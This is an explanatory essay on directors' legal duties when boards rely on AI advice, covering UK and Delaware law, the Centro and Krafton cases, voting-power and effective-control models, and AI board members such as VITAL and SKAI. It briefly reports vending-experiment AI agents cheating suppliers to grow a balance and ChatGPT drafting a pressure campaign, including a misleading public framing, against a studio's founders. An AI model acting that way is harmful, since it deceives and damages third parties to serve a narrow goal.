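Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. Company Law Club's *Directors' duties* reproduces its two exceptions. Directors may follow an agreement by the company that restricts their future discretion, such as a promise to a lender not to sell a factory, and they may act in a way that the company's constitution authorises.

A subscription to an AI tool wouldn't normally fall under the first exception, because it doesn't commit the board to following the tool. A company could try to use the second by requiring directors, in its constitution, to follow a program's investment advice. That might satisfy section 173, but the directors would still owe their other duties, including the duty of care.

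Under section 173, directors may take advice but must judge for themselves whether to act on it, according to ICAEW, a British accountants' institute. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Directors’ duties* adds that directors may delegate their powers if the company's articles (its internal rules) allow it.

Section 174 requires each director to show at least the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and to use any special knowledge they have. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, courts once judged directors only by what could be expected of someone with their own knowledge and experience, so directors who knew less were held to a lower standard. Today, a director who knows nothing about AI must still ask the questions that any careful director would ask about a valuation, and one who used to build such models should notice more.

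### Can software be an expert in Delaware?

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on "any other person", if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the person's expertise. Uebler (2010) explains that boards especially need expert advice when valuing companies, because valuation is subjective and uncertain.

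A program is not a person, so it probably can't be an expert under this section. JD Supra raises the same doubt about California's statute, which protects reliance only on listed kinds of people, such as officers, lawyers and accountants.

But if a finance chief runs the program, checks its work and presents the result as her own report, the directors are relying on an officer. They can also hire an investment bank that uses AI. The software's supplier is a weaker choice because, although it is a legal person, knowing how to build software is different from knowing what a payments company is worth.

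Section 141(e) probably does not protect a director who consults a chatbot at home, because it covers material that somebody has presented to the company. Many directors seem to use AI this way.

The business judgment rule may still protect such a director from liability. Courts applying it presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, so they don't ask whether the decision was wise. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) notes that Germany also has an explicit rule of this kind, while British and French directors get similar protection because rules of procedure and evidence make claims against them hard to win.

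*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that courts should keep deferring to directors only if software informs their judgment and doesn't replace it. The reasoning is sound, because the business judgment rule protects directors' judgment and has little to protect if they didn't exercise any. But courts may struggle to apply this test, because a board that thought carefully and agreed with the software will have voted the same way as one that followed it without thinking.

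### An uninformed board and an inattentive one

Two cases from before chatbots suggest how much courts might let directors leave to software. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of an American company, Trans Union, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested the price to the buyer himself. The directors heard him speak for 20 minutes and approved the sale without a valuation and without reading the merger agreement.

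The price was far above the market price of about $38, and the directors knew the business well. Delaware's Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent. As Helleringer and Möslein point out, the court objected to how the directors had prepared for the decision, not to the decision itself.

Before the meeting, the finance chief had calculated whether a buyer could finance the purchase from Trans Union's own cash, but not what the company was worth. A board can easily make the same mistake with a language model. If a manager asks whether the bank can afford a purchase, the model may write ten convincing pages without addressing whether the price is fair.

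The court also held that Van Gorkom's talk was not a report the directors could rely on under section 141(e), because he had not informed himself about the agreement he was describing. A finance chief who forwarded an AI valuation without reading it would probably give her board no more protection than he did.

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the directors had plenty of information. They sat on the boards of the Centro shopping centre group, and in 2007 they approved accounts with serious errors. One set classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. Managers had prepared the accounts, and the auditor, PwC, had cleared them.

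Justice John Middleton described the directors as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that all seven had breached their duty of care. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, and would have noticed the errors if they had read the accounts with that knowledge in mind. They could have others prepare the accounts and did not have to check every figure, but they had to read and understand the accounts themselves because the law required their own approval.

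The directors also argued that they had too much to read. Some of the evidence about debt was on two pages of a board pack of more than 1,180, and the executive summary of the business plan in question didn't mention it. Middleton replied that a board can control how much information it receives. He accepted that volume might excuse directors for not studying less important papers, but not for failing to study the accounts.

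The ruling is a problem for a director who reads only an AI summary of the accounts, because she would be in much the same position as a Centro director who had read only the executive summary. It is less of a problem for summaries of routine papers, and a director who used them to free up time for the accounts would be following its reasoning. The ruling does not bind British or American courts, and a court might decide differently about documents that directors have no specific duty to approve.

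Middleton later fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the finance chief, who was not a director, from managing companies for two years. The non-executive directors received no penalty beyond the public finding that they had broken the law.

### Codes and guidance

Middleton also consulted a 2006 guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, which told directors to ask whether the accounts made sense. He found it of some help in deciding what the law required, although such guides are often vague and aren't written as legal rules.

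Codes that cover AI could come to matter in the same way. The Institute of Directors in South Africa published the country's King V code in October 2025, for financial years starting from January 2026. The code makes an organisation's board responsible for governing data and technology, including AI. Adoption is voluntary for most organisations, but those that adopt the code must explain how they have applied its principles. A South African court could still use it to help decide what a careful board would have done.

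A March 2026 article on Oxford Law Blogs recommends that a company put a particular manager in charge of each important AI system, review its performance regularly, and give staff a way to report problems to the board. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), from Columbia Law School, adds that Delaware directors don't need to understand how a model works internally, but should make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

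### The chief executive who asked ChatGPT

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a chief executive acting on a chatbot's advice. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough, an arrangement known as an earnout. It also agreed to leave the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of the studio's operations, and to fire them only for cause, such as deliberate dishonesty.

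In May 2025, Krafton's finance staff predicted that releasing the game *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger a payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had already overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". He suggested that being a pushover could breach his duties as a director.

Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned Kim on 2 June that firing the three for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT and got a similar answer, that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel".

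At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal over the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT produced a plan to present the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, lock the studio out of its publishing platform, prepare a legal defence, and combine pressure with incentives.

The court found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. The company posted a message to fans falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. It also took control of publishing on Steam, the online shop where the studio sold most of its PC games. On 1 July it fired all three executives, saying that they planned to release the game too early.

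Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She gave Gill his job back, extended the earnout period by the length of his absence, and barred Krafton from using the studio's board to block the game's release. She left any damages for a later stage of the case.

By the time of the trial, Krafton had dropped its claim about an early release and was accusing the executives of hiding their reduced roles and copying company data. Will found that these reasons were a pretext and that Krafton's real aim was to avoid the payment. She cited the ChatGPT plan, internal messages and Krafton's changing explanations as evidence, but she did not treat asking a chatbot for advice as wrong in itself.

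*How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Mayer Brown lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, attributes much of Krafton's defeat to Kim's ChatGPT chats. But Krafton might well have lost without them, because Kim had also explained his motives to colleagues. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* calls the dismissals "ChatGPT-informed", though Kim had been considering them before he turned to ChatGPT, and the summary of the plan quoted in the ruling doesn't recommend them.

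Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant chats, including the one with the warning about the earnout. The court learned of the warning because he had repeated it to Park, and it had the later plan because he had sent it to another executive. Sidley warns that executives' conversations with AI may lack the confidentiality that protects a lawyer's advice, so the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain them.

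This was a contract case, so the court did not decide whether Kim had breached his duties as a director. The ruling still suggests that a company can't expect to escape responsibility for its actions by showing that software proposed them. Kim received a warning from ChatGPT first and a plan of attack later, and he chose which to act on.

### Approving an acquisition on an AI valuation

Suppose the bank's managers now propose to buy the payments company, which produces £10 million of spare cash a year, for £220 million. Management's AI tool calculates the company's value on the assumption that this cash will grow by 15% a year for five years and by 3% a year after that. It discounts future cash by 10% a year, because money is worth less the later it arrives. The result is £241 million, so the purchase looks like a bargain.

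If the cash grows by only 8% a year for the first five years, as it does at the company's rivals, the same method gives £182 million. The bank would then be overpaying by £38 million.

The directors should read the valuation, the forecasts behind it and the main terms of the purchase contract. They can use an AI summary to find their way around the remaining papers. They need to know which assumptions the valuation depends on, but they don't need to redo the arithmetic or understand how the model works.

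They should then ask where the 15% came from, and how slowly the company could grow and still be worth £220 million. The answer to the second question is just under 13% a year, so the decision depends largely on whether the company can keep growing much faster than its rivals. Directors who know the market may judge this better than software that has seen only management's figures.

Directors should also ask what instructions the managers gave the tool, how many times the managers ran it, and whether any results were left out. If the managers ran it five times and showed the board only the highest valuation, the directors would need to see the other four.

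The people behind the valuation may have interests of their own. Montagnani and Passador compare AI tools to human advisers with conflicts of interest, citing a Delaware case in which the court faulted directors of the food company Del Monte for not questioning such advisers properly. The bank's directors should find out whether the tool's supplier will earn more if the purchase goes ahead, and whether the managers who chose the assumptions will receive a bonus. In Delaware, they should also have a named officer or outside valuer check the analysis and take responsibility for it, which would give them a better claim to protection under section 141(e).

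The minutes should record who ran the tool, which version and assumptions they used, what the directors questioned, and why they decided to go ahead. Montagnani and Passador want boards to document disagreements with software, since a board that never records any may seem to have followed the software automatically. Recording why the directors agreed is just as useful. But the minutes have to describe a discussion that took place, and a list of AI-generated questions that nobody asked would be misleading.

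Suppose the company's cash then grows by only 8% a year. Directors who had challenged the 15%, heard a credible explanation and recorded their reasons would probably not be liable in Britain or Delaware, even though the bank had overpaid by £38 million. Middleton's ruling also distinguishes a mistake from a lack of care. Directors who had seen only the £241 million figure would have a much weaker defence.

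### Who bears the loss?

The bank would bear the loss first. It might sue the tool's supplier, but software contracts often limit what a customer can recover. If the bank's contract capped damages at the yearly fee of £100,000, it could recover less than 0.3% of its loss.

The bank could also sue its directors. In Britain, section 232 of the Companies Act prevents a company from exempting them from liability for negligence, although it may buy them insurance. But since the year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware has allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many have done so. A board as badly prepared as Trans Union's might therefore pay no damages today.

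This protection has limits. As Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains, Delaware directors can still be liable for disloyalty if they completely fail to set up a system for monitoring the company, or set one up and knowingly ignore it. This is a particular concern with delegated decisions. If the bank's loan program illegally rejected applicants for two years and the board had never arranged for anyone to report on it, the directors could face a greater risk of liability than if they had approved one bad acquisition.

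The European Union's AI Act adds to the pressure to supervise such programs. It requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to decide who gets credit or a job. Montagnani and Passador stress that the act doesn't regulate boards directly, but they expect it to influence what courts demand of directors. A board's own tool for summarising papers is much less likely to count as high-risk.

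### Could directors breach their duty by not using AI?

Directors have to inform themselves before they decide, and German law requires them to act on "appropriate information". Helleringer and Möslein think that as AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, directors who ignore it will find it harder to claim that they were well informed. They expect directors to come under a duty to use AI, which they call the "AI judgment rule", and suggest that courts might eventually require boards to use AI to correct their own biases.

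Their evidence that AI provides better information is thin. The main example is a 189% rise in sales that Coca-Cola reported after using data and AI in its marketing. Software that chooses advertisements can learn from millions of customers, but a board deciding on a major acquisition may have only a few comparable cases. In the IMD experiment, executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts of Nvidia's share price than those who talked to one another.

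Helleringer and Möslein acknowledge that predictions are of little use when past data don't resemble the present, as in an unprecedented political crisis. They also cite studies in which people struggled to combine AI advice with their own reasoning and tended to rely completely on the advice. A duty to consult AI could therefore conflict with the duty to exercise independent judgment. Finally, they note that directors may weigh the cost of more information against its benefits, so a board wouldn't have to buy every available tool.

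Common practice alone probably won't settle what directors may leave to software. Middleton considered what directors usually did relevant but not decisive, and following the usual practice did not excuse Centro's board. An American court reached a similar conclusion about new technology in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owners responsible because the boats lacked working radios, even though most tug owners did not yet provide them.

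Radios were cheap, and the forecasts came from a source that sailors already trusted. A court might also blame a board for skipping a cheap, reliable check, such as having software compare the accounts with the company's list of debts. It would have less reason to blame a board for not asking a chatbot whether to buy a company. At Centro, such a check might have caught the misclassified debt, although directors who read the accounts carefully would also have caught it.

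## How can one tell who actually made a board's decision?

A court can usually determine who is liable for a bad decision, but that person may not be the one who made it. In the Centro case, managers prepared the faulty accounts and the directors were held responsible for them. Board minutes don't help much either, because they can show the same vote for a director who studied a proposal for a week and one who copied a chatbot's recommendation.

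One way to quantify the problem is to calculate how often a single vote could change the result. The other is to estimate how often a board knows too little to do anything except follow advice.

### How often could one vote change the result?

A member's voting power is the share of possible voting patterns in which that member's vote changes the result. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) traces the idea to Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946. The measure is usually named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who reinvented it in 1965.

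VITAL joined five human partners at Deep Knowledge Ventures, so an equal vote was one vote in six. The five humans can vote yes or no in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If an investment needs four of the six votes, VITAL's vote decides the outcome only when exactly three humans are in favour. This happens in 10 of the 32 cases, or 31%, and each human's vote is decisive just as often.

By 2017, according to Appier, VITAL had a veto instead. If an investment needed both VITAL's support and a majority, VITAL's vote would decide the outcome whenever at least three of the five humans were in favour, which happens in 16 of the 32 patterns. A human's vote would decide it only if VITAL supported the investment and the other four humans were evenly split, which happens in 6 of 32.

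These figures are the same whether or not VITAL also has a vote, because a motion it supports needs three human votes in both cases, making four out of six with VITAL's vote or three out of five without it. Once VITAL had a veto, its vote added nothing, so changing its title from equal member to observer made no difference to its voting power.

A veto mainly gives its holder the power to block decisions, though. Felsenthal and Machover describe how the sociologist James Coleman separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. If every pattern of votes is equally likely, changing VITAL's vote would have stopped every investment that passed but rescued only a third of those that failed, because the rest had too few humans in favour.

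Samruk-Kazyna's board had eight members, including SKAI, after Yerbolat Dossayev joined on 20 December 2025, according to KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025). If all eight vote and a proposal needs five votes to pass, SKAI's vote is decisive when exactly four of the other seven members are in favour. This happens in 35 of the 128 ways those seven can vote for or against, or 27%.

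There is no public evidence that another board member has controlled SKAI's vote. But suppose, hypothetically, that one of the human directors did. That director would have two votes and would decide the result whenever three or four of the other six members were in favour, which is the case in 35 of the 64 possible voting patterns. The director's voting power would double to 55%, while that of each of the other six would fall from 27% to 23%.

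Felsenthal and Machover also explain how to price a vote. Suppose an outsider will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and has no idea how the members will vote. Controlling one member's vote is then worth that member's voting power times £1 million. For SKAI's vote on the eight-member board, this is about £273,000. An operator who could dictate SKAI's answer would have that control without paying for it.

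### What voting power leaves out

All these figures are calculated as if the members voted by tossing coins. Felsenthal and Machover defend this as a way to measure the power that the rules alone give each member. They compare it to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful. Actual influence also depends on how persuasive members are, what they want and how strongly.

When board members usually agree, a single vote is less likely to be decisive, but a veto becomes more powerful. If each of SKAI's seven colleagues independently approved nine proposals in ten, its vote would be decisive only about 2% of the time. If each of VITAL's five colleagues independently favoured nine investments in ten, at least three of them would be in favour 99% of the time, so VITAL's support would settle almost every case.

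The eight-member calculation also applies only to a full board, which Samruk-Kazyna never had in 2025 because Dossayev missed all three meetings after his election. With seven members voting and four votes needed, SKAI's vote would be decisive in 20 of the 64 ways the other six could vote, or 31%.

Counting how often a member is on the winning side is even less informative. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The other five countries had two or four votes each, and a proposal needed 12 votes to pass under the main voting rule. The other countries' votes for a proposal always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. Yet Luxembourg would have been on the winning side half the time even if it had voted at random. If Samruk-Kazyna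 announced that SKAI had voted with the majority on every item, that would not be evidence of SKAI's influence.

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a rival measure of voting power that treats a vote as a contest for a fixed prize shared by the winners. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that it suits most committees, because a committee's decisions affect winners and losers alike. It suits software even less, since a program receives no share of the prize.

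Neither measure captures persuasion. An analysis that changes five directors' minds matters far more than one vote, but it doesn't affect anyone's voting power.

### How often does a board follow advice it can't judge?

Aghion and Tirole built a simple model of this problem. In it, a board has the right to decide, and an adviser investigates the options. The board learns enough to decide for itself on a share E of matters, and the adviser learns enough to recommend an option on a share e.

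If the board is informed, it chooses what it prefers, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser is informed, the board follows the recommendation. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The adviser therefore effectively decides a share (1 − E)e of all matters, where E is the probability that the board is informed and e is the probability that the adviser is.

Suppose the adviser is software that is informed on 90% of matters. If the directors inform themselves on 30%, the software effectively decides 63% of matters (0.7 × 0.9). If they start to rely on summaries and inform themselves on only 10%, its share rises to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), even though the software has not improved and the company's rules have not changed.

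| Matters on which directors inform themselves | Directors decide | Software effectively decides | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 9% |

This isn't necessarily bad for the company. It depends on how closely the recommendations match what an informed board would have chosen, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. Suppose that following the software produces, on average, 90% of the value of the board's own best choice. Directors who study 30% of matters then obtain 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.9, or 86.7% of the maximum value, and those who study 10% obtain 82.9%. A busy board might reasonably accept that loss to save time. If congruence is only 50%, studying 10% of matters instead of 30% lowers the result from 61.5% to 50.5%, and the extra reading looks much more worthwhile.

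The directors also choose how much to study. In the model, they stop when the cost of studying a little more equals (1 − αe)B, where α is congruence, e is how well informed the adviser is, and B is the value of the directors' best choice. They therefore study less when the adviser is better informed or more trustworthy.

As a result, better software gains control both because it is informed on more matters and because directors study fewer themselves. Suppose the software's preferred choice matches the directors' 80% of the time, and the marginal cost of study rises with the share of matters studied, E, as 2E × B, where B is the directors' benefit from getting their preferred choice. If the software is informed on half of matters, directors study 30% and the software effectively decides 35%. If it is informed on 90%, directors study only 14% and the software's share rises to 77%. That share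 would have been 63% if directors had still studied 30%.

The model simplifies the board into one person who understands a proposal either completely or not at all, whereas directors often understand part of it and disagree with one another. It also assumes that an uninformed board would rather follow the recommendation than do nothing, which may not be true of a risky acquisition. E is hard to measure because a director who has skimmed a summary may sincerely believe she is informed.

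### Does the model work for software?

The adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model has interests of his own, which software may not. He might prefer a project that helps his career or takes less work, and he tries less hard if he expects to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company does best when its managers have slightly too much to supervise, because their subordinates can then be confident that good ideas won't be overruled.

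This part of the model doesn't apply to a program, because a board can reject its advice without discouraging it. The information available to the program depends mainly on its design and on the data its operator provides. A board therefore has less reason to hesitate before overruling a program than before overruling a manager.

The formula for effective control still applies despite the objection, because it requires only that an uninformed board follow the recommendation. Congruence also still matters, because a recommendation can differ from what the board would want if the software made a mistake or its instructions favour the supplier or management. Software can also act much like a self-interested adviser without having any interests, as the vending models did when they cheated suppliers to increase a bank balance.

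A more serious problem is that a language model may produce a confident recommendation without enough information, whereas the adviser in the model admits when he has learned nothing. If the directors can't tell when this happens, they will follow the software on everything they haven't studied, which is 70% of matters in the first example and 90% in the second. The extra 7% or 9% are decisions that neither the directors nor the software had enough information to make.

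### Who set the question?

Boards rarely publish enough information for anyone to calculate these shares. Aghion and Tirole suggest rougher methods, such as using questionnaires, checking whom decisions benefit, counting how often superiors overrule advice, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek.

Attempts to influence an adviser can be a good clue to who made a decision, even when the adviser is a program. Google Ventures' algorithm had no seat on a board, but investors at the firm sometimes manipulated its inputs to get the rating they wanted, according to Axios. They would have had little reason to do this if they could have ignored the rating. The firm generally followed the algorithm when it gave a deal a red light, and Axios called it the "de facto investment committee".

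To find out who made a decision, one should start with the people who chose the agenda, the data and the instructions before the vote. According to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014), the human partners at Deep Knowledge Ventures might suggest a type of company for VITAL to consider, and VITAL did its analysis before the board decided. Dmitry Kaminskiy, who headed the board, had also co-founded the Moscow research centre that licensed VITAL to its British supplier. That is a reason to ask who could influence VITAL's recommendations, though it doesn't show that he did. It is also unclear who writes SKAI's instructions.

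The procedure for combining directors' opinions can also determine the result. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss what happens when a group votes on connected questions. Suppose three directors of a bank agree that it should buy a payments company only if the price is fair and the growth forecast is credible.

| | Is the price fair? | Is the forecast credible? | Should the bank buy? |
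|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The bank buys the company if software polls the directors on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the majority's answers, but not if it polls them directly on the purchase. Whoever chose the procedure determined the outcome, even though every director answered honestly and nobody changed their mind.

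### How often does the board reject the advice?

Suppose two boards each follow their software's recommendation on 95 of 100 matters. On the first board, the recommendation matches what the directors already wanted in 90 cases, and they follow it in five of the ten where they initially disagree. On the second board, the directors initially disagree in 40 cases and follow it in 35 of them. Both boards reject the advice five times, but the software changes five decisions on the first board and 35 on the second.

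Rejections therefore show little about who made a decision unless the board records what its members thought beforehand. Counting rejections also misses the proposals that managers drop in advance. If a fund's managers never submit a company that VITAL would rate poorly, the fund could go years without a veto.

### What would have happened without the software?

Directors could write down a provisional vote before seeing the software's recommendation, as in the test suggested for Kirin's committee. If they then change their minds, they should record why, since the discussion may have persuaded them rather than the software. Their notes wouldn't show any influence the software had on the board papers, but earlier drafts might, if managers kept them.

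The board could also have someone else write the instructions and run the software again on the same documents. If the recommendation reversed, and the directors would have followed either recommendation, the person who wrote the original instructions had more control over the decision than the software did.

Unanimous decisions are harder to analyse. If eight directors approve a purchase that needs five votes, no single vote changes the result, but somebody still made the decision. In such cases it is more useful to ask who persuaded the directors, or whether they would all have agreed without the advice they received.

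Samruk-Kazyna could collect some of this evidence fairly easily. The fund says it evaluates its board every year and brings in an independent consultant at least once every three years. Its 2025 self-assessment used a questionnaire, and the fund could add a question asking directors on which matters, if any, SKAI had changed their minds. According to its annual report, the fund also worked in 2025 on AI tools for assessing boards' performance. It would do better to use something other than SKAI when assessing SKAI itself.

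### Who can remove the system?

The power to remove an adviser gives a board less control when removal is expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which a superior lets a subordinate act and steps in only if the expected loss exceeds the cost of intervening. If replacing a board's software would cost £2 million, the directors might sensibly put up with bad advice that costs the company £1.5 million.

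Kazakhstan's government can end the terms of Samruk-Kazyna's directors early, according to *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, so the government could remove SKAI without the board's agreement. The other directors may be able to ignore SKAI's analysis, but they don't have the same power to remove SKAI.

Google Ventures eventually stopped using its algorithm as a gatekeeper, though it continued to use data as an aid. By 2022 the firm had nearly 40 investors managing about $8 billion. They had grown more confident in their own judgement and were frustrated when the algorithm recommended against putting more money into companies the firm already owned. No single mistake seems to have prompted the change.

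The firm generally obeyed the algorithm for years, though it could presumably have dropped it at any time. The power to remove a system shows who could take back control, but it doesn't show who exercised that control on a particular day.

### Is control enough, or must someone be answerable?

Authority requires more than control over the outcome, so a program may lack it even if these tests show that it determined nearly all of a board's decisions. A storm can determine whether a ship sails, but it has no authority over the captain. A decision-maker should at least be able to consider reasons for and against the options.

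List and Pettit set a higher standard for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. They argue that an organised group, such as a company, can meet these conditions, and that its members can also be responsible for their own part.

Control is therefore necessary on their account, but not sufficient. A scoring formula like VITAL's might control an investment without understanding anything about it. A language model comes closer, since it can compare arguments and respond to objections. People disagree about whether it understands them, but either way it has no money to pay damages.

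List and Pettit also explain how two agents can control the same thing at different levels. A company can ensure that its bills get paid by giving the job to a clerk and replacing the clerk if necessary, while the clerk makes each payment. In the same way, a board can control how the company chooses investments while software determines which ones it chooses. But the board has this control only if somebody checks the results and is prepared to intervene, so it has very little if it would not notice two years of bad choices.

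Some lawyers want liability to reflect this sort of control. Aghion and Tirole cite the view that directors and parent companies should face more liability when they supervise fewer activities, presumably because they have more time for each. Such a rule seems fair to an overloaded director, but it could reward people for joining too many boards. If software made supervision easier, directors would, by the same reasoning, have less of an excuse for not knowing what their company was doing.

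Control and answerability are best judged separately. Whoever controls a decision has effective authority over it, even without answering for it, and anyone who wants a different decision has to influence them. Answerability gives people a reason to use that authority carefully. The worst arrangement is one in which an operator can steer the decision without the directors' knowledge and only the directors face the consequences.

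### The tests applied

Counting how often Krafton rejected ChatGPT's advice would be misleading on its own. The company followed most of ChatGPT's plan, but its chief executive, Changhan Kim, had already decided what he wanted.

In Project Vend, the answer depends on the decision, since Claudius chose the stock and prices but people checked its purchases.

"Unknown" in the table means that there is no adequate public evidence.

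| Case | Who set the agenda, data and instructions? | How often was the advice rejected? | What would have happened without it? | Who could remove it? | Who was answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Partners could suggest types of company; control of data and instructions unknown | Unknown; the board reportedly agreed not to invest without its support | Unknown; the firm named no blocked investment | Deep Knowledge Ventures | The firm and its human directors |
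| SKAI | The chairman leads the board; control of SKAI's instructions unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The government | The fund and its human directors |
| Tang Yu | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | NetDragon | The company and its human managers |
| Krafton | Kim chose the aim and the questions | Krafton followed most of the plan, but Kim did not accept the initial warning as final | Kim might still have tried to avoid the payment, perhaps by other means | Kim could stop consulting ChatGPT | Krafton |
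| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the agents; Claudius chose stock and prices | The AI chief executive refused about 11% of requests for leniency; the rate for human checks is unknown | Someone else would have had to choose stock and prices | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The companies running the experiment |
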